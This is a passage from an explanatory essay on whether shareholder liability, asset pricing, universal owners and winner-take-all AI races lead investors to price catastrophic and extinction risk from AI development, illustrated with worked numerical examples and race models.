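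The rule would bind whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims, or earlier if managers already knew that claims were very likely, so that shareholders could not escape liability by selling once trouble appeared. If the company dissolved first without a successor, its last shareholders would be liable. Later buyers would not be liable for the old claims.

For the $1.5 trillion developer, this would raise the $10 trillion disaster's expected cost to shareholders from $15 billion to $100 billion, as long as courts could collect. The safeguards, which cost $12 billion, would then be worth $50 billion to shareholders, who would want them even under strict liability.

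The main dispute is whether courts could collect from shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss Leebron's view that pursuing thousands of scattered shareholders would cost more than it was worth. They answer that bankruptcy trustees already collect from thousands of debtors, and that institutions held about 45% of American shares. They also assume that damages would seldom exceed a company's value by more than five times. On that assumption, an investor with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would face a loss of about $25,000.

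The $10 trillion disaster goes slightly beyond this assumption. It would leave $8.5 trillion unpaid, or about 5.7 times the company's value, so the same investor would lose her $5,000 and owe about $28,300 more. She could probably pay. Collecting $8.5 trillion from all the shareholders would be harder, because many would have to sell other investments at the same time, in the aftermath of a disaster. Personal bankruptcy would also limit what each of them pays, so unlimited liability would greatly raise the cap on their losses but not remove it.

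Critics of the proposal also pointed out that a court in one American state may struggle to enforce a judgment against shareholders in another, and even more against shareholders abroad. This is a serious objection for companies whose shares anyone in the world can buy. If only domestic shareholders had to pay, the shares would be worth more to foreigners, who might end up owning more of the most dangerous companies.

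Owners might also hand dangerous businesses to people with little to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman cite a Texas oil trader who offered to take on both the ownership of refiners' oil while it was at sea and the liability for spills, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American holdings and move to Switzerland, out of reach of American courts. Hansmann and Kraakman expect such people to be scarce in industries that need a lot of specialised equipment, because lenders won't finance all of it, so the owner must supply the rest. That reasoning fits companies that train the largest AI models better than it fits small firms that build products on top of them.

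The other reply concerns the cost of capital, meaning the return a company must offer to attract investors. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that unlimited liability would raise it, since the purpose is to make share prices reflect the harm that companies do. The dispute is about its other effects. If each shareholder could owe the entire bill, investors would have to watch one another's wealth, and rich people might avoid shares. Most of these problems disappear if each shareholder owes only a proportionate part. Large stakes in risky companies would still become less attractive, leaving fewer big shareholders to supervise managers. Hansmann and Kraakman think this loss would be small, but they concede that the merits of unlimited liability depend on facts that are hard to establish. They conclude that defenders of limited liability now have to justify it.

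Their case is persuasive for disasters a few times larger than the company, where shareholders could pay and the threat of having to would change what they want from managers. It is weaker for the very largest disasters. In *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability*, Glynn suggests making top corporate officers liable instead. The officers' fortunes would cover little of a $10 trillion bill, but they make the decisions, and the prospect of personal ruin might influence them more than a fall in the share price.

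### Why unlimited liability does not reach extinction

All these proposals depend on a victim who can sue, a court that can give judgment and a defendant who can pay, and none of these would exist after human extinction. Shareholders would lose the value of their shares, as they would under limited liability, but would not have to pay for the other losses. The plan that raised a company's value from 98.0 to 106.7 while adding a percentage point of extinction risk would therefore raise it by the same amount under unlimited liability.

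Limited liability matters only for catastrophes that people survive. Abolishing it would not change shareholders' calculations about extinction. A legal penalty can discourage a company from risking extinction only if a court imposes it beforehand, which is the reasoning behind proposals for punitive damages after near misses.

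## If everyone is exposed to the risk, why are the companies that create it not charged for it?

In standard finance theory, investors can remove most risks by diversifying, so they demand extra return only for the risks that remain. This seems to contradict the argument that investors leave catastrophic AI risk out of the price, which relies partly on the risk being non-diversifiable. According to that argument, nobody can escape the risk, so nobody gains by avoiding the companies that create it.

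### How investors charge for a shared risk

Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a drug company that has a 1% chance of failing this year. Her average loss is $100, but she could lose all $10,000. If she instead puts $100 into each of 100 such companies with unrelated drugs, her average loss is still $100, but she will almost never lose more than $500. Investors who spread their money this way deduct only the average loss from the price they offer, so they outbid anyone who wants a larger deduction. A depression is different because it can bankrupt many of the 100 companies in the same year, when she may also have lost her job.

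The capital asset pricing model, which William Sharpe and other economists developed in the 1960s, turns this reasoning into a formula:

expected return = safe rate + beta × (market's expected return − safe rate)

Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, and is unrelated to the β that stood for impatience. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 15% when the market falls 10%. If safe debt returns 4% and investors expect 9% from the market, they want 11.5% from an AI developer with a beta of 1.5 and 7% from a grocer with a beta of 0.6. They will pay $89.69 for the developer's shares and $93.46 for the grocer's if each has an average payoff of $100 in a year.

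By this logic, a company whose worst accident would drag down the whole market should look very risky to investors, and its shares should be cheap. But analysts estimate beta from past price movements, none of which reflects an AI catastrophe. To work out how much extra return investors should demand for bearing that risk, we need a theory of rare disasters.

### What rare disasters do to share returns

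Economists developed such a theory to explain why shares in the G7 countries have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. A standard model with only ordinary ups and downs gives an extra return of 0.16 points when γ, which measures investors' dislike of risk, is 4. In 1988, the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that the rest might compensate investors for the risk of rare collapses like the Great Depression (Barro and Jin, 2020).

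Many economists doubted that such collapses were frequent or deep enough. Barro answered them with his count of twentieth-century disasters, which had a yearly probability of 1.7% and cut output per head by 29% on average. When he put these figures into the model, with γ at 4, the extra return on shares rose to 3.6 points, or 5.4 points if companies carried a typical amount of debt. The deepest disasters account for most of this extra return. Disasters that cut output by a quarter would have to begin in about 14% of years to explain the full 7 points, compared with only 1% of years for disasters that cut it by half.

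The model's success depends on γ. If γ is 3 instead of 4, the extra return with debt is only 2.4 points. The model also makes share returns far too steady, varying by about 5 percentage points a year against 23 in the data. Barro suggested that the perceived probability of disaster might rise and fall, which would make prices swing more. He did not build that into his model, but later researchers have pursued the idea. The model is therefore better evidence that investors charge for rare disasters than of how much they charge.

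The model implies that each extra percentage point of yearly disaster probability adds about 3 points to the extra return investors want from shares relative to government debt. If AI raised that probability from 1.7% to 2.2%, they would want about 1.5 points more, which is a sizeable charge. But it would apply to shares in general, including those of companies that don't create the risk, such as grocers. It would also reflect only the risk of a survivable catastrophe, since the risk of extinction adds nothing to the extra return.

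### The company's own losses and everyone else's

Investors charge a company for the risk that its shares will lose value in a disaster, but they have no reason to charge it for making the disaster more likely, except where its conduct reduces what their own shares will pay.

Suppose again that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve consumption. With γ at 2, a dollar paid only if the disaster happens costs 3.8 cents today, while a dollar paid only if it doesn't costs about 94 cents. Every asset in the table pays $100 if there is no disaster.

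| Payoff in the disaster | Price if the probability is 1% | Average return | Price if the probability is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $94.05 | 5.3% | $93.10 |
| $50 | $95.95 | 3.7% | $96.90 |
| $100 (a safe bond) | $97.85 | 2.2% | $100.70 |
| $150 | $99.75 | 0.8% | $104.50 |

Investors do charge for disaster risk here. A share that would become worthless in a disaster has to offer a return about 3 percentage points higher than the safe bond's. An AI developer that would go bankrupt from victims' lawsuits belongs in the first row, and a grocery chain that would lose half its business belongs in the second. A developer whose systems survivors would need more than before could belong in the last row.

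The right-hand column gives the prices after somebody doubles the probability of the disaster. Suppose an AI developer did this by skimping on safeguards, and would lose half its business in the disaster, like the grocer. Its share price changes by exactly as much as the grocer's, because the calculation doesn't include who caused the disaster. If the disaster would wipe out the developer, its shareholders lose 95 cents a share, but so do the shareholders of an airline that would also go bankrupt and had no part in causing the disaster.

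The grocer's price rises because frightened people try to save more, which pushes up the price of anything that will still pay something in hard times. Barro found the same effect in his model. If the yearly probability of a worldwide disaster rises from 1.7% to 2.5%, with γ at 4, shares go from 19.6 times earnings to 37 times. If the danger threatens only one country, and that country trades in world markets, its shares become cheaper relative to earnings. The worldwide result relies on an assumption that ties people's dislike of risk to their willingness to postpone spending, and models that separate the two can produce a fall in price instead. The higher price does not mean that the grocer's shareholders are better off. Their average payoff has dropped from $99.50 to $99, and a disaster is now twice as likely.

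The cost of a company's conduct to everyone else never reaches its share price. Take the plan that raised a company's value from 98.0 to 106.7 while adding a percentage point of extinction risk, and suppose that all the other assets in the world would pay 10,000 between them if humanity survived. The added risk then has two financial costs:

cost to the company's shareholders = 1% × 110 = 1.1

cost to the owners of everything else = 1% × 10,000 = 100

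The company's value of 106.7 already includes the first cost. The second is an externality. The shareholders bear only about 1% of the financial cost of the extra danger.

As standard theory predicts, investors demand a higher return for a risk they can't diversify away. But they demand it from every company the risk would hurt, in proportion to how much it would hurt that company. A grocer that an AI catastrophe would hurt therefore has to offer investors a higher return, even though AI developers create the risk.

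### When a catastrophe makes AI shares worth more

The last row of the table resembles the case in Chen's model of a singularity, where fear of a catastrophe raises the price of AI shares. That fear makes it cheaper for a company in that position to raise money.

The model has two groups. Ordinary households trade shares in listed companies, while AI owners hold private stakes that the households can't buy. Each year there is a small probability of a singularity. If it comes and humanity survives, total consumption rises by 50%, but the households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as in ordinary times.

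In that future, listed AI companies' dividends more than triple, while those of other companies grow by only 20%. AI companies therefore go from paying 15% of all dividends before the singularity to 32% after it. This means an AI stock pays far more when households most need the money. The table shows what households will pay for each dollar of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | Price of AI shares per dollar of dividends | Price of other shares per dollar of dividends |
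|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Under Proposition 2 in the paper, the gap between the two kinds of share narrows as extinction becomes more likely. At a 0.5% yearly chance of a singularity, the gap is 4.4 if humanity is sure to survive it and 3.2 if there is a 20% chance of extinction. Protection against hard times is worth buying only if someone is alive to collect on it, and extinction removes the futures in which AI shares pay best. In this model, the threat of extinction therefore costs AI companies more than it costs others. But this penalty, like the extra 84 cents that the developer lost earlier, depends on when the shares pay and not on who causes the danger.

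AI agents using Anthropic's Claude wrote everything in the paper after Chen's preface except most of one appendix, and Chen corrected a few errors by hand. In the preface, he says that Proposition 3 is incorrect as written. Under this proposition, households might rationally block AI development that would make society richer, because they can't insure themselves against losing out. Chen says the result would hold if the model left out extinction risk, and that he should have told the agents to leave it out. He also says that consumption after an extinction would be better modelled as undefined than as zero. Neither problem undermines the prices when extinction is impossible, and anyone can check some of those prices by hand. For example, the paper's formula gives 11.1 for other shares at a 0.5% chance, which matches the table.

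It is much less clear whether real prices contain such a premium. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but that faster earnings growth explains part of the difference. Optimism about AI profits would also raise technology share prices. The premium should shrink as private AI companies list their shares, because households can then buy more of the businesses that might displace them. Anthropic's listing is a step in that direction, though some of the companies that will matter most may not exist yet.

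Fear of an AI catastrophe could raise or lower an AI developer's share price, depending on the kind of catastrophe. The danger that AI companies will end up owning most of the economy while everyone else becomes poorer may make their shares worth more today. But if terrorists used an AI model to start an epidemic and courts held its developer responsible, the developer's shares would be worth little just when survivors were poor, so investors will want a discount for that risk.

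### An investor who owns everything

The best counterargument is that some investors own both the AI developer and the grocer. A universal owner, such as a large pension or index fund, owns part of almost the whole market, so it shares in the losses that one company causes at others. It would therefore judge the plan very differently from an investor who owns only the developer.

| | Value without the plan | Value with the plan | Change |
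|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 98.0 | 106.7 | +8.7 |
| All other assets | 9,800.0 | 9,700.0 | −100.0 |
| Total | 9,898.0 | 9,806.7 | −91.3 |

A fund with 1% of everything gains 0.087 on the company and loses 1 on the rest, so it should object. An investor with 1% of the company and nothing else gains 0.087 and has no financial reason to object. An investor breaks even when their percentage of the company is about 11.5 times their percentage of everything else. Founders and early investors will usually be well above that ratio, and index funds well below it.

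Two American legal scholars have built theories on this kind of arithmetic. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that large diversified funds should support shareholder proposals that reduce systematic risk, his term for the risk that diversification can't remove. He draws on the same theory of investing as the capital asset pricing model. Investors care about risk as well as return, and a diversified fund has already removed the other risks, so the way to make its clients better off is to reduce the risk that is left. Gordon sees broad index funds, which copy the whole market and charge very little, as the natural candidates to do this. The article discusses three risks that such funds might try to reduce: climate change, financial instability and social instability.

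Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at the harm that companies in the same portfolio do to one another. A fund that owns both an oil producer and businesses that climate change will damage has a financial reason to want less oil produced. She uses this to explain why institutional investors jointly pressed fossil fuel producers to cut emissions substantially. Her argument also challenges a common assumption in company law, that all shareholders want their company to make as much money as possible. Condon points out that minority shareholders who together form a majority may sometimes steer a company away from maximum profit.

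The theory is right about who loses from a reckless AI plan, but a universal owner has a weaker reason to object than the table suggests. Suppose the company's new system would also make every other business 1% more valuable if humanity survived. The total with the plan would then be about 9,904, slightly more than the 9,898 without it, so a universal owner that cares only about money should vote in favour, even though the extra risk means 80 million deaths on average. Such an owner counts the damage to all its assets, which is much better than counting the damage to one company, but it will still accept a good deal of danger from a technology that is expected to make the whole economy more valuable.

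Market prices could also mislead a fund. In the earlier example, the grocer's share became more expensive when the survivable disaster became more likely, so a fund that watched only the market value of its portfolio might not notice the danger. To notice it, the fund would have to estimate what its assets would pay, and what its clients would need, in scenarios that have never happened.

### What keeps universal owners from acting

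Index fund managers don't own the assets they manage. Suppose a manager charges 0.03% a year, or $300 million, to manage $1 trillion. If the plan goes ahead, the manager's clients lose about 0.92%, or $9.2 billion, but its yearly fees fall by only about $2.8 million. Rival funds that track the same index lose the same percentage, so no client has a reason to switch. A manager that spent $20 million fighting the plan would be helping its competitors' clients at its own shareholders' expense.

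A pension fund that manages its own money avoids that conflict but still has to justify the effort. In Sustainable Investor's *A New System for Stewardship*, the interviewee Nazarova-Doyle says many pension funds are stuck because they can't measure what a system-wide problem costs them. She gives the example of low pay, which may widen inequality and eventually hurt companies' profits, and says that effect is nearly impossible to model. The chance that one AI developer's decision causes a catastrophe is even harder to model.

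The law is unsettled on two levels, the first of which is what a fund may do with its clients' money. In 2025, two groups of American state officials sent opposing letters to Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock. Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers*, complained that the other group's idea of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in clients' interests, would make managers passive. They argued that investors whose portfolios span the economy can't avoid the largest companies and must be free to press them. But they defended this pressure as a way to earn "durable, risk-adjusted financial returns", so their letter offers little support to a fund that wants to vote against a profitable plan because the plan might kill the fund's members.

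The second level concerns what a company's directors may do. The law professors Kahan and Rock, replying to Gordon, gave priority to a "single firm focus", under which directors look after their own company and not its shareholders' other investments. Directors who followed that rule would adopt the plan, since it raises the company's value by 8.7. Gordon (2023) objected that law and practice have already moved away from such a rule. Listed companies have long had both diversified and undiversified owners, whose interests differ, and courts have made considerable allowance for the interests of controlling shareholders. He also accepts that current institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can get involved. His point about controlling shareholders does little to ease the concern here, because an AI company's controlling shareholder may well be a founder with most of his wealth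 in the business, who gains from the plan.

Competition law is a further obstacle. A universal owner usually holds shares in several rival AI developers and might want all of them to slow down together. That may make everyone safer, but companies that jointly restrict what they produce can also raise their prices, and a regulator may find it hard to tell whether the owner wanted safety or higher prices. *A Welfare Function for Shareholder Engagement*, a 2021 comment on Condon's article, lists anticompetitive activity among the important questions her argument raises. A fund would probably run less legal risk by asking each developer separately for particular safeguards, but a developer has less reason to agree if it expects its rivals not to adopt them.

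Even a determined group of funds may not have enough votes to block the plan. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company through shares that carry ten votes each, and everyone else's shares carry one. The founder then has about 53% of the votes and can approve the plan even if every other shareholder opposes it. He receives 0.87 of the plan's gain, and his losses on other assets are tiny if he owns little else.

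Large funds have contested this kind of control. In May 2026, the heads of three public pension systems with more than $1 trillion between them objected to the reported plans for governing SpaceX, which also develops the Grok AI models, as a listed company (NYC Comptroller, 2026). They said the arrangement would favour management more than any other in an American listing of that size. Anthropic's separate classes of shares raise a similar question. The SpaceX objection concerned shareholders' power in general, not catastrophic risk, but shareholders without that power can do little about any risk.

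### What large funds have asked of AI developers

There is little public evidence that universal owners press AI developers about catastrophic risk. Norway's $2.1 trillion sovereign wealth fund owns shares in some 7,000 companies, which makes it about as close to a universal owner as any investor. Its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, strongly supports AI and has called companies that don't adopt it "complete morons", according to Geo News' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). About half of the fund's 700 employees build their own tools with Claude.

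Tangen worries about AI mainly as a financial bubble. In Digi.no's *Tangen*, he says that different things used to go wrong at different companies, but now a single thing could sink much of the portfolio. Realtid's *Oljefonden på hal is* reports that the fund's own analysis suggests a broad fall in AI shares could cost it a third of its value, and that it can't easily reduce its exposure because it holds companies roughly in line with their weight in the index. A fund that fears AI companies will earn less than investors hoped has reason to want AI developers to succeed commercially, which could make it less willing to ask them to slow down.

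New York City's pension funds came closer to what the theory predicts. In October 2026, Mark Levine, the elected official who oversees them, wrote to Amodei urging Anthropic to pause its stock market listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. He cited Amodei's own call for a slowdown and media reports that the prospectus mentioned catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, according to Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA*.

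The funds had about $330 billion in assets, including only $7 million in Anthropic. If Anthropic adopted a plan like the one in the example, their stake would gain about $620,000, while an extra percentage point of extinction risk would reduce the value of their other assets by about $3.4 billion. No portfolio calculation includes the risk to the lives of the more than 750,000 people who receive pensions from the funds. At $10 million a life, the same percentage point would cost those people another $75 billion.

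Levine's letter is evidence that a universal owner may object in public, but it does not show that the objection changes anything. Anthropic listed the following month. Levine had asked the company to delay selling shares, not to stop training a particular system, and a delay would have slowed its work only if it couldn't raise the money elsewhere. He is also a politician and may have had reasons for writing besides the funds' returns.

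The listing also makes it harder for the funds to avoid investing in Anthropic. The city tracks the Russell 3000, an index of American shares. A spokesperson told AFP that the funds would automatically become long-term investors in Anthropic once it joined the index, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. They would buy the shares whether or not Anthropic had addressed Levine's concerns.

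## Do winner-take-all markets reward investors for accepting more danger?

Unlike universal owners, the early backers of an AI company often own a large part of it and little or nothing of its rivals. If the market is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever finishes first earns nearly all the profits, these backers may earn more when their company accepts more danger to finish first.

### Why venture funds depend on a few winners

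Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies. According to *On Power Laws*, an essay on venture investing, they lose money on about 65% of their investments and make most of their gains from about 4%. At Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, two companies (Airbnb and Dropbox) once accounted for about three-quarters of the portfolio's value.

Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies, with results roughly like these.

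| Number of companies | Each returns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | $0.3 million | $19.5 million |
| 31 | $2 million | $62 million |
| 4 | $50 million | $200 million |
| 100 | | $281.5 million |

Without the four big winners, the fund would have turned $96 million into $81.5 million. Its manager therefore has more to gain from finding a fifth big winner than from avoiding a few failures. The investor Andrew Chen reports in *Why startups are hard* that the best funds lose money on about as many investments as good funds do, but that their biggest winners bring in 90% of their returns. Returns may be less concentrated than these figures suggest. Cambridge Associates' *How Concentrated Is Value Creation in Venture Capital?* examines each year's 100 best deals and finds that those outside the top 10 still returned 8.5 times the money invested on average.

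Limited liability makes bold plans even more attractive. Suppose a careful plan would certainly make a company worth 20, while a bold plan has a 10% chance of making it worth 300 and a 90% chance of leaving it worthless after causing 20 in harm that it can't pay for.

| | Average value to investors | Average value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Careful plan | 20 | 20 |
| Bold plan | 30 | 12 |

A fund with 100 such investments can expect about ten successes, so it will prefer the bold plan. But investors don't value a wide spread of outcomes for its own sake. If success were worth 150 instead of 300, the bold plan would be worth only 15 on average, and the fund would choose the careful one.

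### A race between two companies

Suppose two AI companies are racing for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. Haste makes a company more likely to win but also makes extinction more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why haste might increase the risk of extinction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. According to the paper, developers are safe only while they can control AI more capable than any they have built, and a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

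If both companies are careful, the risk of extinction is 2% and each has an even chance of winning, so each is worth 98% of 50, or 49. If one is hasty, the risk rises to 5%, and the hasty company has a 70% chance of winning. If both are hasty, the risk is 8% and each again has an even chance of winning. The table shows what a company is worth in each case.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
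|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 49 | 28.5 |
| It is hasty | 66.5 | 46 |

Haste adds 17.5 to a company's value whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Each is then worth 46 instead of 49. The extra six percentage points of extinction risk mean 480 million deaths on average, but each company's shareholders lose only 3. Their loss would be the same if the disaster left survivors but made both companies worthless.

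An investor who owns both companies has 98 if both are careful, 95 if one is hasty and 92 if both are hasty. This investor prefers care, like the universal owner who objected to the reckless plan.

A penalty could also change the companies' choice. If haste led to fines or lost customers costing more than 17.5 on average, each company would do better to be careful whatever its rival did. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models such a penalty. A developer that ignores safety precautions may be exposed, in which case customers reject its product and it earns nothing. If this penalty applied in the example, a company with a careful rival would prefer to be careful only if it expected haste to be exposed with a probability above about 26%.

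### How steep the rewards have to be

The result changes if haste does little to help a company win. Suppose it raises the chance of winning from 50% to only 51%. A hasty company with a careful rival is then worth 95% of 51, or 48.45, which is less than the 49 it would be worth if it were careful. If its rival is hasty, the company is worth 46.55 if it is careful and 46 if it is hasty too. Both companies will therefore be careful without any agreement or penalty.

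The steepness of the rewards also determines how much danger a company will accept. With a careful rival, haste pays as long as the resulting risk of extinction is below this limit:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − 49 / (100 × chance of winning if hasty)

| Chance of winning if hasty | Value at a 5% risk of extinction | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 48.45 | 3.9% |
| 52% | 49.4 | 5.8% |
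| 55% | 52.25 | 10.9% |
| 70% | 66.5 | 30% |
| 90% | 85.5 | 46% |

A market can be far from winner-take-all and still reward some danger. Even if the companies split the profits, one that expected haste to raise its share from 50% to 52% would gain from adding three percentage points of extinction risk, because the break-even share is about 51.6%. If the winner's share were much larger, much larger risks would be profitable.

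A bigger prize doesn't have this effect. If the prize were 200, every value in the game would double and the companies would make the same choices. People often justify the race by the size of the market. SpaceX put its potential market at $28.5 trillion in its prospectus, according to *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay arguing that the first company to build AGI won't receive the windfall it expects. Even if SpaceX's figure is right, it doesn't measure how much more the winner would earn than the runner-up. A bigger prize does weaken fixed penalties, because at 200 the average penalty would have to exceed 35.

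### More rivals, and more information about them

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

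A team receives 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Investors who own only one company in a winner-take-all race have an e of 1, because they get nothing whether a rival wins or humanity dies. Investors with equal stakes in every company have an e of 0, so they have no reason to want any company to cut corners.

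Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Lowering s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

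With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, s is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for other cases, keeping μ at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

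In all these cases, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams or when teams have more information. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to win, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams with no information lack these reasons to take extra risks.

Both patterns have exceptions. If μ is 5, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capability create a lower risk than two that know only their own (67% against 78%).

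In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development, which supports the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a simplified game may behave differently from executives, but the finding suggests that a company's attitude to danger could change with its competitive position.

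More rivals can also make the race more dangerous because they disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

### When companies can respond to each other

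In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two companies change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

The outcome depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster would strike if the companies raced. Let α be the rate at which a company's progress raises its own profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slower, safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two limits, either outcome is possible. Both companies would usually be better off slowing down in this range,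 but each will race if it expects the other to. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Companies can slow down together only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if companies can keep new models hidden for longer, each can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), slow detection can lead both companies to race until disaster strikes. The same happens if each has too little trust that the other will ever stop. This qualifies the earlier result that learning how capable a rival is may tempt a company to cut corners, since learning that the rival has stopped may persuade it to stop too.

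Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more companies, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate". Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar result for the United States and China. Neither result describes an investor who cares only about money, since a share's value can't fall below zero. The results better fit founders and governments, who also have their own survival to consider.

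Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that giving each company more money always speeds up AGI. The extra money can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because they spend some of it on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Investors who finance a new competitor may therefore do more harm than investors who give the same sum to an existing company.

### How much the contest matters

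In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) directly varies how steep the rewards are. Three labs race from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the baseline, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are tied.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the hazard enough:

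required reduction = labs × discount rate + effect of a month's lead × (labs − 1) × prize share

The discount rate is 0.25% a month, a month's lead raises a lab's odds by about 7.5%, and the prize makes up half of the industry's value. The required reduction is therefore 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because none would fall behind.

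| How much the prize depends on speed | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the baseline | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Not at all | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds every lab | 69 months | 6% |

These figures depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the steepness of the rewards so that labs would race at the speed he had assumed. The table shows how much steepness could matter, but it isn't evidence that real rewards are steep. The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. If the baseline probability is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, compared with 91% in the table. Slowing down helps only because safety research continues in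 the meantime, and if that research achieved nothing, a longer race would just add months of danger.

In Gan's model, one careful lab can't reduce the risk much alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

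### How steep are the rewards in 2026?

There are good reasons to doubt that one company will take the whole market. The technical lead has changed hands often, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have followed the leaders within months. When Anthropic began the process of going public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that its lead "could be fleeting", particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI. Some business customers were already looking for cheaper models. If customers can switch to an equally good product after a few months, finishing first earns a company only a few months of extra profit.

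Axios also called a winner-take-all market unlikely because most institutional investors will hold all the leading AI companies. This reasoning applies better to investors than to the market, because each company may still gain a great deal by beating the others.

High valuations are consistent with investors expecting either one winner or several. Axios expected that three American companies might list in 2026 at more than $1 trillion each. If three companies are each worth $1 trillion, investors may expect all three to prosper, or they may expect one to be worth $3 trillion and the others nothing, without knowing which. Share price movements would be more informative, because in a winner-take-all market good news about one company's technology should lower its rivals' share prices.

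The strongest reason to expect steep rewards is that AI may eventually do most AI research. The leading lab could then use its better systems to improve its AI faster than rivals could improve theirs. In Gan's baseline, a lab takes about 15 months to get halfway to the most advanced AI and only 3 more to cover the other half. A rival 3 months behind would be only halfway when the leader finished. It would still catch up 3 months later unless the leader used that time to secure customers, chips or political power that the rival could not win back.

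Nobody has yet seen whether a lead of that kind would last, and the recent changes of leader are weak evidence about a period when AI does most of the research. But if companies and their backers believe that the next lead will be permanent, they will accept far more danger to win it than today's competition would justify.

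## Which AI losses can investors price, and do they stand in for catastrophe?

In the race between two companies, haste added 17.5 to a company worth 49. If haste had also led to fines, lawsuits or lost customers costing more than 17.5 on average, both companies would have been careful even if no investor priced extinction. People who expect share prices to make AI safer rely on such losses. They can accept that a share's value does not reflect extinction and that limited liability caps what shareholders lose in a survivable catastrophe. They claim that the conduct that makes a catastrophe likely also causes smaller failures, and that the same precautions prevent both.

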